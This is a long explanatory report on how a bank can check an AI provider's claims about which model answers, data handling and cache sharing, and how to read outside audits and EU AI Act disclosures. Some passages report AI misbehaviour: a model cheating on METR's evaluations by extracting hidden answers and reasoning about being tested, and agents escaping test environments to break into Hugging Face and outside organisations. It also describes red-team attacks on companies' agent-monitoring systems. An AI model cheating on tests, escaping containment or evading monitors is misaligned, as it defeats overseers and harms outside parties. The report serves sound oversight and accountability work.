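Something similar happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes made between 4 March and 16 April. One was meant to clear old reasoning once from a session idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it on every later turn, so the model seemed forgetful. Anthropic didn't reproduce the problems at first through its own use of the tool or its evaluations, and it again credits its users, especially those who sent specific, reproducible examples. The API was unaffected. A customer that tested only the API would have missed the problems, so a test should use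 the same product that employees use.

Stella Laurenzo, a Claude Code user, analysed 6,852 of the tool's session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing straight away. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in her analysis, but that the symptoms they describe match closely. The bank has similar records. If it keeps each draft next to the letter the employee sent, it can use the amount of rewriting to track quality across all 40,000 letters, with no extra grading.

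### Whether the named model is answering

A provider could save money by quietly answering with a smaller model, or with a quantized one, whose weights are stored less precisely. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) designed a test for this in *Model Equality Testing*. They sent the same 25 prompts to a service and to a reference copy of the model, collected about ten replies to each, and counted the positions at which pairs of replies matched. If replies from the same source match each other noticeably better than replies from different sources do, the two sources are probably not running the same model in the same way. In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models.

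The researchers then tested 31 services from nine companies that sold access to Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave replies that differed from those produced with Meta's published weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar. One company's version of Llama 3 gave replies about as different from those of Meta's version as the replies of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. These differences don't prove that anyone swapped a model, since a mistake in how a service picks words from the model's probabilities could also cause them.

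Cai and colleagues tested how easily a dishonest provider could escape detection. They trained classifiers to tell quantized models from the originals, but the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model its name revealed at most its family, and a hidden instruction could change the answer. The test from Gao and colleagues also did no better than chance when only 20% of replies came from a quantized model. Log probabilities, the model's scores for the words it might have written next, are a stronger signal, but only some services return them. In March 2025, OpenAI offered the top 20 and Anthropic offered none.

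The invented bank has a more basic problem, because all these comparisons need a trustworthy copy of the model and the bank's provider doesn't publish one. A customer that buys through a reseller can use the developer's own service as the reference. *KBF* (2026) describes a test of this kind, which identifies a model by the limits of its knowledge. The test caught all 155 substitutions that the researchers tried and raised no false alarms in 16 control cases. Such tests are needed because *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found resellers whose replies under the names GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 differed measurably from the official ones.

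A bank that buys directly can still check whether the model has changed over time. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheap way to do so. With randomness turned down to the minimum, a model starts its reply to most prompts with the same word every time. For a few prompts, two first words are almost equally likely, and the service sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model makes one of the words more likely, and the other stops appearing. To find such prompts, the researchers sent random ones three times each and kept those that produced more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most commercial services. They tried the method on 131 services, and it cost about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that also use only the replies.

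The bank could run this check every day and start the full test with graders only when the check finds a change. The check would show that the service had changed, but not what had changed or whether the letters were worse, because a new chip or compiler can also change the check's result. *API-TAIL* (2026) warns that honest providers also alter their outputs through undocumented settings and default instructions, which a careless test would report as fraud. The provider could have kept its promise about the weights in all these cases.

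Providers may not explain a change even when a customer finds one. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights. Two of the providers the researchers contacted, Lambda and Nebius AI, replied that they couldn't share details.

### Whether customers share a cache

Customers can test very few claims about data handling from outside, but they can test whether a provider shares one prompt cache among its customers. To save computing, a provider may keep the partly processed form of a recent prompt, so that the next prompt with the same beginning gets a faster answer. If all customers share one cache, a stranger can send a guess at another customer's prompt, and a fast reply shows that somebody sent that text recently.

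Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024 for *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*. They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account, then sent a prompt with the same first 95% from another account and timed the first word of the reply. They compared 250 such timings with 250 for entirely new prompts. Eight providers cached prompts, and seven of them shared the cache among all customers. OpenAI was among the seven because of an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for searching. For Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, only accounts within the same organisation shared a cache, as both companies' documentation stated.

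The researchers reported their findings to the providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending the sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation, and OpenAI fixed its embedding model. The researchers could not reconstruct other people's prompts, but warned that this might be easier where prompts follow a known template with a gap for personal details, as the bank's prompts appear to.

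Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, repeated the exercise in late 2025 with OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks. All three now kept different customers' caches separate. The separation failed when requests went through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, because OpenRouter used its own credentials with each provider and all its customers looked like one organisation. At Groq, every test prompt from one OpenRouter user drew on another user's cache, while at OpenAI 4.8% did. The separation returned when users supplied their own credentials. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but did not respond after Fahey sent an invitation. A customer that buys through an intermediary should ask whose credentials it uses with the developer.

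### Proofs that the provider would have to supply

Providers could show which model is answering by supplying evidence with each reply. *NanoZK* (2026) notes that only contracts currently deter them from substituting a different model. Researchers have proposed several kinds of evidence, all of which need the provider's cooperation.

Some chips have a sealed area that lets a customer check which software and weights are running inside it. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model this way, and its total throughput fell by less than 3% when it was serving 64 requests at once. The customer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and needs a way to know which weights the chip should report.

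In Karvonen and colleagues' method, the provider and a checker use the same random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. More than 98% of the words and word fragments in their outputs matched, and 300 of them were enough to expose a heavily quantized model. The checker needs the model's weights, so the bank couldn't run this check from outside. Visiting auditors might be able to, if the provider let them run its model on machines they trusted.

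In other schemes, the provider publishes a cryptographic commitment, a kind of sealed fingerprint of the model that it can't alter later. The scheme in *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) added only 0.97% to the provider's computing time for Llama 2. Zero-knowledge proofs go further by showing that a computation was correct without revealing the secrets in it, but they have been very slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate, based on an earlier system, that the proof alone would take about 18 days for a reply of 2,000 word fragments.

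*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reduces the computing needed for a proof by proving only a random sample of the model's computation, after the customer already has the reply. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, tiny by frontier standards, took about 450 seconds on a graphics chip, and an ordinary computer can check it in about a hundredth of a second. But at the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Tightening that limit to a tenth takes about 6.6 times as much work per proof. The first version also leaves out content from other models, such as separate safety classifiers, so it might not explain the bank's October letters if a filter had caused the change.

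### What the replies cannot show

A customer can't tell from the drafts whether the provider deleted a letter or who opened it. The customer can detect caching, but only because it changes the speed of a reply.

It is almost as hard to check whether the AI company trains on the bank's prompts. The bank could put an invented customer with a very unusual name into its prompts and ask later models about that person. If a model gave the invented details, that would be strong evidence that the company had broken its promise, but the test could easily miss training that did happen, because models don't repeat most of what they trained on.

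Testing also misses behaviour that is rare or appears only in situations the bank never thought to try. To rule out a failure that happens once in 40,000 letters, the bank would need about 120,000 drafts without that failure. Finding out whether a model would deceive its users or help a criminal is work for specialist evaluators.

The contractual ban on reverse engineering also limits the tests, and Anthropic may suspend a customer that it reasonably believes has broken the ban. Sending old complaints and grading the replies is clearly ordinary use. Timing the cache is less clear, because Gu and colleagues used the same measurements to learn something OpenAI had not published about how its embedding model was built. Before running tests like that, the bank should describe them to its provider and get written agreement.

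## Using outside evaluations of the model

Specialist evaluators test for things the bank can't test with its 500 old complaints. One might spend three weeks trying to get a model to write working attack software, or give it hard programming tasks and check whether it solves them or fakes the result. Some also review the developer's safety practices, such as how it decides that a model is ready for release and whether it monitors the AI agents its own staff use. A SOC 2 audit doesn't include either kind of work. The bank will rarely commission such evaluations, so it mostly has to judge what others have published.

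### What evaluators can see

In 2024, outside audits of the leading models mostly relied on black-box access, which is roughly what the bank already has. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes two deeper kinds of access. White-box access lets auditors work with the model's weights and internal calculations. They can then compute which inputs will break its safeguards instead of guessing, or retrain it slightly to check whether its refusals hide a dangerous ability. "Outside-the-box" access gives them information about the model, such as its training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results. Later proposals add interviews with staff.

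*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues in favour of black-box tests that auditors can easily query an AI system repeatedly and see from its answers how it would behave in practice. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. This is compatible with the case for deeper access, which helps auditors find out what a model could do with prompts that nobody tried in black-box tests.

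Deeper access also creates a security risk for the developer, because evaluators can be hacked too. METR, a nonprofit evaluator in California, disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to public models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, according to its *Updates*. One remedy is a secure environment where auditors can run their tests but can't take the model away, and where the developer can't see which tests they run.

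### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) turns these kinds of access into a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. It defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party checking of a developer's safety and security claims and practices, using deep and secure access to non-public information.

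| Level | Length | What auditors see | What they could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API, with filters on and off, plus a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of logs, decision records, and staff from several departments | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
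| AAL-3, high | Several years | Everything inside all models, training data, and internal messages about safety | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The whole company and its hardware, with inspections at short notice | Evasion methods that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call the cost figures very uncertain. In January 2026, they described AAL-1 as the best that evaluators were achieving at the time and recommended it as a minimum for all frontier AI. They set AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The top two levels were not yet feasible.

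AAL-2 is the first level that would help much with the bank's question about which model is answering. Auditors at that level check statistically that the model they examined matches the one in service. They also repeat a sample of the developer's tests, which could expose a company that published only its good results.

The proposal mainly argues that auditors should examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one part of it can mislead. For instance, an accurate audit of the provider's flagship model might be irrelevant to a bank that uses the cheaper one. The provider could also loosen a filter the week after the auditors leave. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and want the conclusion to lapse automatically when one of those assumptions stops being true.

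An AAL-1 audit would cost between 15% and 30% of the bank's annual contract (ignoring the exchange rate), which is too much for the bank alone. Split among the 40 banks in the earlier pooled audit example, it would cost each bank between $7,500 and $15,000, and a $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost each bank $25,000. A group could therefore afford either audit, but getting the provider to agree and finding people able to do the work would be harder.

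Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in the same month (Fortune, 2026). AVERI is a think tank, not an audit firm, so the bank shouldn't expect an AVERI report on its provider. The Decoder reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies, and that pressure from business customers and insurers could push developers towards audits even without a legal requirement. In April, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed the case for auditing organisations instead of individual models, and the weaknesses of American state laws, in *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage*. Illinois has since passed what KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* describes as the first American law to require third-party safety auditors.

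### What companies have shown METR

METR studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI agents. Donations fund most of its work, and it accepts no money from AI companies, although they give it a lot of free access to their models. Apollo Research, another evaluator, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be fairly paid. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models since 2023. Developers cooperated on 12 of them, and the other three cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen. None of the 15 covers a Google model, so a bank that uses Gemini would find nothing there about its supplier.

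For the June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, OpenAI gave METR API access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's unedited reasoning and OpenAI's written answers to a questionnaire about risk.

METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours if it left those attempts out, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures reliable. It still concluded that the model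 could not fully automate AI research, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. METR also saw the model reasoning about the evaluation environment. This weakens the results, because a model may behave better in what it identifies as a possible test than in ordinary use.

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published summary. METR (2026) says that both sides understood this review as a check for confidential material, and that METR changed no conclusions because of it. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

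Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had less control over METR's assessment of them in February and March 2026. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make such an operation hard to shut down.

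None of the four companies could veto that public report, but they saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. Each company could also remove non-public information about itself, or leave the exercise without the public finding out. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that METR depends on good relations with the companies, and that this affected how hard it pushed back on redactions. It also says that METR left out some unflattering claims it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite safety comparisons between companies, though a bank choosing between two providers would want them.

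METR does publish unwelcome conclusions. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report included a section on the danger that AI could speed up AI research, and METR (2026) wrote in its review, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR found that a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. Anthropic's argument also relied heavily on evidence it had not published. METR had seen some of this evidence through other projects, but its updated review did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

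METR has examined company systems most directly by trying to break them. In spring 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Later, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new weaknesses.

OpenAI also let investigators in after a serious incident. In July 2026, a group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days on OpenAI's premises, mostly studying one week of the agents' activity. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) opens by stating that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers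 can't check that statement, but including it is much more useful than leaving it out.

### The government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, test advanced models. In 2025 they worked with OpenAI and Anthropic by voluntary agreement, whereas the European Commission now has legal powers to evaluate models.

Both companies described the work in September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Combined with another technique, the flaws let an attacker take over the user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, using details OpenAI had not published, and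 submitted more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access, including to unprotected versions of its models and its filters' scores for individual messages.

These are good examples of outsiders finding real faults. But the companies wrote both accounts, so they decided how much to tell customers about the companies' own failures. The accounts also concern attacks and dangerous misuse, so a bank would learn nothing from them about the accuracy of a letter.

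### OpenAI's safety cases

Outside reviewers can do more when a developer gives them its whole argument to criticize. In a safety case, a company states a claim, such as "this model cannot leave its test environment", breaks it into smaller claims and attaches evidence for each one. A reviewer can then ask whether the evidence is true and whether it is enough. METR, for example, questioned whether Anthropic's staff survey was enough evidence.

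OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) introduced safety cases at the company and a review before a model moves from research to use by staff and then to release. That August, OpenAI had paused its largest planned training run of one type and begun rewriting its safety rules after an unreleased model reached outside systems during an internal test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

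If only the developer's own staff have checked a safety case, customers are still relying on the developer's assurance, though in a more useful form than a policy document. Under the AAL-2 proposal, outside auditors would receive the unredacted case and verify most or all of it. The bank could reasonably ask its provider whether an outsider has done such a review and whether customers may read the conclusion.

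### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides.

OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

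Korbak said OpenAI had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni had carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

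The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, if somebody broke a confidentiality rule while doing legitimate work with an evaluator. Whatever the truth about these three, employees who don't know what they're allowed to share will probably say less to the next evaluator. It isn't clear that cooperation stopped, since METR published its attack on OpenAI's monitoring systems 13 days later, though the fieldwork may have come before the dismissals.

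A customer can therefore check how an evaluator got its information, because logs and direct tests are less vulnerable to this problem than interviews. The bank could also ask whether the evaluator's contract with the provider lets it speak to employees without a manager present.

### How the bank should read a report

Suppose the bank's provider sends it a five-page summary by an outside evaluator. The evaluator tested the model for four weeks in February through an API, with the safety filters switched off. The provider had the right to approve the text. The main conclusion is that the evaluator found no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.

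The bank should first compare the version tested with its own pinned identifier. Developers often give evaluators a model before release, and the bank approved its version in March, so the two may differ. Even if the weights match, the bank's letters pass through a router and filters that the evaluator did not test. Next, the bank should check what the provider could remove from the report and whether the evaluator states that any removal affected the conclusions. A finding of "no evidence" after four weeks covers only what one team tried, and a better-equipped team might have found some.

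The report rates roughly AAL-1 on this scale. Its conclusion is still useful to the bank, which doesn't want to depend on a company whose product causes a disaster. But the bank can learn almost nothing from it about complaint letters.

One reason is that the evaluators chose what to test with other risks in mind. OpenAI's governance framework for frontier models, for example, covers catastrophic and systemic risks, which don't include a wrong letter about overdraft charges. Brundage and colleagues include unreliable behaviour in their proposed audits, but only where it could plausibly cause large-scale harm. When they compared their categories with recent AI incidents, they set aside a case of invented citations in a book as too minor.

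The tests also measure something different from what the bank needs to know. An evaluator looking for danger wants to know whether a model can ever do a task, and might reasonably count it as solved if at least one of ten attempts works. A model that succeeds on 20% of attempts would then pass about 89% of the time. The bank sends each customer one letter, so it cares about the 80% of attempts that fail. A model can also get a reassuring result on cyberattacks because it isn't very capable, which could make it worse at drafting difficult letters.

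The parts of such reports about the company may be more useful to the bank than the parts about the model. If outsiders have found weaknesses in how a provider monitors its own AI agents, the bank should ask whether the provider has fixed them and whether those agents can reach customers' prompts. These questions belong with the bank's other security questions, and neither the SOC 2 report nor the bank's own tests are likely to answer them.

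Findings about cheating or concealment matter more as the model is allowed to do more on its own. An employee currently reads every draft, so a model's cheating on programming tests is only a fairly remote concern for the complaints department. If the bank later lets the model close complaints or issue refunds by itself, and judges it by how many complaints it closes, the finding would be directly relevant, and the bank should test for similar cheating before making the change.

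## Using what the law makes providers disclose

Outside evaluators choose their own questions, and the provider often has a say in what they publish. The EU's AI Act lets some customers ask for information themselves. It requires companies that sell general-purpose AI models (a category that includes all frontier models) in the EU to document each model and share part of that documentation with companies that build on it.

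### What the Act entitles a builder to

Article 53(1)(b) of the EU AI Act requires model providers to give documentation to companies that build on their models. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, the documentation must give these companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and help them meet their own obligations under the Act. Providers may withhold trade secrets. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, its size and architecture, the formats it accepts, and the type and origin of its training data. The list does not include test results, which providers must document for the authorities to see on request.

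Builders don't need a contract with the developer to request this information, because the disclosure duty covers any company that intends to integrate the model. The bank can therefore ask before it signs. If it used Claude through a cloud platform, it would lose Anthropic's audit clause but could still ask Anthropic for the information.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. The Commission's consolidated text, which marks amended passages, shows no change to Article 53. The main delay is to the rules for high-risk AI systems, which now start on 2 December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

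### Whether the bank is a builder or a user

The Act calls a builder a "downstream provider", meaning a company that provides an AI system with a model integrated into it, whoever made the model. Springlex's *Article 89 Monitoring actions* reproduces the definition. A company that only uses a finished system is a deployer, as the bank would be if its employees pasted complaints into ChatGPT. If the bank bought complaints software that ran on a frontier model, the software vendor would be the builder.

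The invented bank has written its own software, which adds the bank's instructions to each complaint, sends both through the API and shows the draft to an employee. Under the Act, a company can be the provider of a system it develops for its own use if it does so under its own name or trademark. The bank is therefore probably a downstream provider as well as a deployer. Its model provider might object that a prompt and a text box are not enough to count as an AI system, so the bank should have its lawyers put their reasoning in writing.

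Being a builder also brings obligations. Since August 2026, companies that provide systems for generating text have had to mark the output in machine-readable form, with a grace period until 2 December for systems already on the market (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). That rule may apply to the bank's letters. If the bank calls itself a builder to get documents, it can't reasonably call itself a user to avoid marking its letters.

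### The documentation form, field by field

Providers can show compliance by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its transparency chapter includes a form with each field marked for builders, the Commission's AI Office, national authorities, or some combination of these.

| Part of the form | What builders get | What only authorities get |
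|---|---|---|
| General information | Provider's legal name, model identifier and versions, release dates, any earlier model it was based on | Evidence that the model is authentic, such as a hash or the web address of the service |
| Model properties | Architecture, types and maximum sizes of input and output, number of parameters as a range | Design choices and the reasons for them, exact number of parameters |
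| Distribution and licence | Channels open to builders, type of licence, extras such as evaluation code | Level of access through each channel, the licence itself |
| Use | Acceptable use policy, intended or prohibited uses, suitable kinds of system, tools, hardware and software needed | Nothing further |
| Training process | Nothing | Main steps, and reasons for the key decisions |
| Training data | Types of data, categories of source, how the provider cleaned it | How the provider obtained it, amount, main characteristics, checks for unsuitable or biased material |
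| Computing and energy | Nothing | Training time, computation and energy used |

Providers should give builders their part of the form without waiting for a request. Authorities have to ask for information, state their purpose and set a deadline. Providers must update the form when something relevant changes and keep old versions until ten years after the model's release. Builders are entitled only to the latest version, so the bank should save every copy it receives.

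The form helps a little with the bank's question about data. It has a box for "user data" among the categories of source, and a provider that leaves the box empty has stated that it didn't train the model on such data. A tick might refer only to people using the provider's consumer chatbot, so the bank would have to ask whether business customers' prompts were included. The most useful field for identifying which model is answering goes to the authorities, and for a remote service it may contain only a web address.

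The form has no field for known weaknesses, but a builder may ask for any other information it needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations for its own system. Signatories have to answer within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances. The bank could ask how reliable the model is on banking rules that changed too recently to be well covered in its training data, or whether it writes worse letters in the bank's language than in English. It could also ask about the October change, though the provider might reply that routers and filters aren't part of the model.

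The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta had not signed by July 2026, according to Soares. Both must still comply with Article 53, but neither has promised to answer requests within 14 days. The code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

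### Complaining to the AI Office

If the provider sends only a marketing brochure, the bank can complain to the AI Office under Article 89(2). The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains the procedure. The bank fills in a form in any official EU language, explains why it counts as a downstream provider, describes the breach and attaches what evidence it has. The complaint is confidential but not anonymous. The bank can also complain about breaches of the provider's cybersecurity and risk assessment duties.

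The Commission's page gives no deadline for a decision. If the Commission opens proceedings because of a complaint, it must hear the complainant before dropping them, but a bank whose complaint never leads to proceedings has no such right. Companies that only use a model can't use this channel. The Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* is open to everyone but excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55.

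### What the Commission can do to a provider

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, which is 300 times the €2 million that typical terms would let the bank recover, but the bank wouldn't receive any of the fine.

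The Commission can also see much more than any customer. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can require all the access that the provider's employees have, including to the weights and the machines that host the model. It can make the provider switch off any logging that would reveal what the Commission looked at. When it appoints outside experts, it has to consider whether they have had contracts with the provider in at least the past 12 months, which could rule out some experienced evaluators. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

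The European Commission describes technical dialogues with providers as its first tool of choice and says it may use formal powers when those aren't enough. The AI Office also has few people for the work. In July 2026, it had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, Soares reported. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget.

### The agents that left their test environments

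The first major use of these powers came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, ‘AI must remain under human direction’, citing Euronews). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in October that the first requests covered security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models, but she did not name the companies.

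On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. The exemption covers models not yet on the market, so it would be a much weaker defence if the agents ran on a model already on sale. It also excludes testing "in real world conditions", but that phrase seems to describe planned trials, not an accidental escape. The Commission's best argument is probably Article 55, which makes developers of the most advanced models assess risks from a model's development as well as its use. People familiar with the matter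 told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

If the lawyers are right, the Commission could question a provider about the model the bank uses but have little power over the provider's unreleased models. The bank would learn little directly in either case, because the Commission must protect business secrets in the replies.

### What California and New York make public

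California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how they secure unreleased weights. With each new model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and stating how far outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets but must describe what kind of information they removed and why. They report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days, but not to customers.

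New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has similar requirements and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It also sets up an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks. Neither law requires an outside audit, but the Illinois law passed in 2026 does.

The bank can use these reports to check an evaluator's summary. If the provider's sales team mentions an outside evaluation that is missing from the report for that model, the bank should ask why. But both laws are about catastrophes. California's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but a customer misled by such a statement can't sue under that law.

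### What Anthropic's filing tells customers

Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026. American law requires such a filing to include audited accounts and to describe material risks and legal proceedings, so it is much better evidence of whether Anthropic's service will last than a SOC 2 report. OpenAI's customers have no equivalent while the company remains private.

Parts of the filing help answer customers' other questions. According to Fortune, a company held by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the vote on almost everything, while a separate trust elects most of the board. Outside shareholders therefore couldn't force Anthropic to loosen its data terms, though the founders might choose to. Infobae reported that Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September, while engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the work. A bank could ask Anthropic how its engineers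 review changes to the systems that handle customers' prompts.

If a filing contains a materially false statement when it takes effect, people who bought the shares can sue the company under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 without proving that it meant to deceive them. The directors and the banks selling the shares are also liable unless they can show that they checked with reasonable care, so they have a reason to read the draft closely. But an accounting firm audits only the accounts, not a figure such as the share of code that Claude wrote, and the American securities regulator does not vouch for the filing's accuracy. Customers who own no shares can't sue under section 11.

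Fear of lawsuits also leads companies to warn investors about almost anything that could go wrong, so a listed risk may be remote. The bank can still compare the list with what the sales team said. If a salesperson promised uninterrupted service and the filing lists a shortage of computing capacity as a risk, the bank should ask about that risk.

### If the provider's answer is wrong

If the provider told the bank that its model writes as well in the bank's language as in English, but the provider's own tests showed otherwise, the answer would probably breach Article 53. However, nobody routinely compares such answers with the test results. The bank could find the problem by grading its own letters, but it wouldn't know whether the provider knew about it.

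The AI Office could find out, because it can demand the test results and fine a provider that sends false ones. A complaint from the bank would give it a reason to look. But it has few staff and will probably put escaped AI agents ahead of one bank's badly written letters. A fine also wouldn't compensate the bank.

The bank would do better to attach the completed form and the provider's written answers to the contract, with a promise that they are accurate and that the provider will send updates. A false answer would then be a breach of contract, and the bank could act on it without waiting for the AI Office.

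## Using the work of government supervisors

The AI Office supervises a provider because of the models it makes, whereas financial supervisors have reason to examine a technology company because hundreds of banks may depend on it. In November 2025, the EU named the first suppliers it would supervise directly, and the UK followed in July 2026. American bank regulators have had a similar power since 1962. There is no public sign that any of them has used these powers on OpenAI or Anthropic.

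### Why supervisors examine suppliers themselves

When many banks share a supplier, one fault can hit all of them at once. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026) describes an October 2025 outage in shared cloud infrastructure that affected numerous financial firms. *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a Treasury finding that more than 65% of UK organisations rely on the same four companies for their infrastructure. According to PayTechLaw's *Digital Resilience in Reality*, EU supervisors blamed third parties for almost a third of the major technology incidents that financial firms reported in 2025. Those third parties include other financial firms and IT companies within a firm's own group, so outside technology companies caused a smaller share.

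A single customer can't do much about this. The invented bank sees only its own contract, so it doesn't know how many other banks would lose the service at the same time. Supervisors can find out because they collect contract data from every firm. They can also order firms to stop using a supplier, which worries a provider more than losing one €2 million contract.

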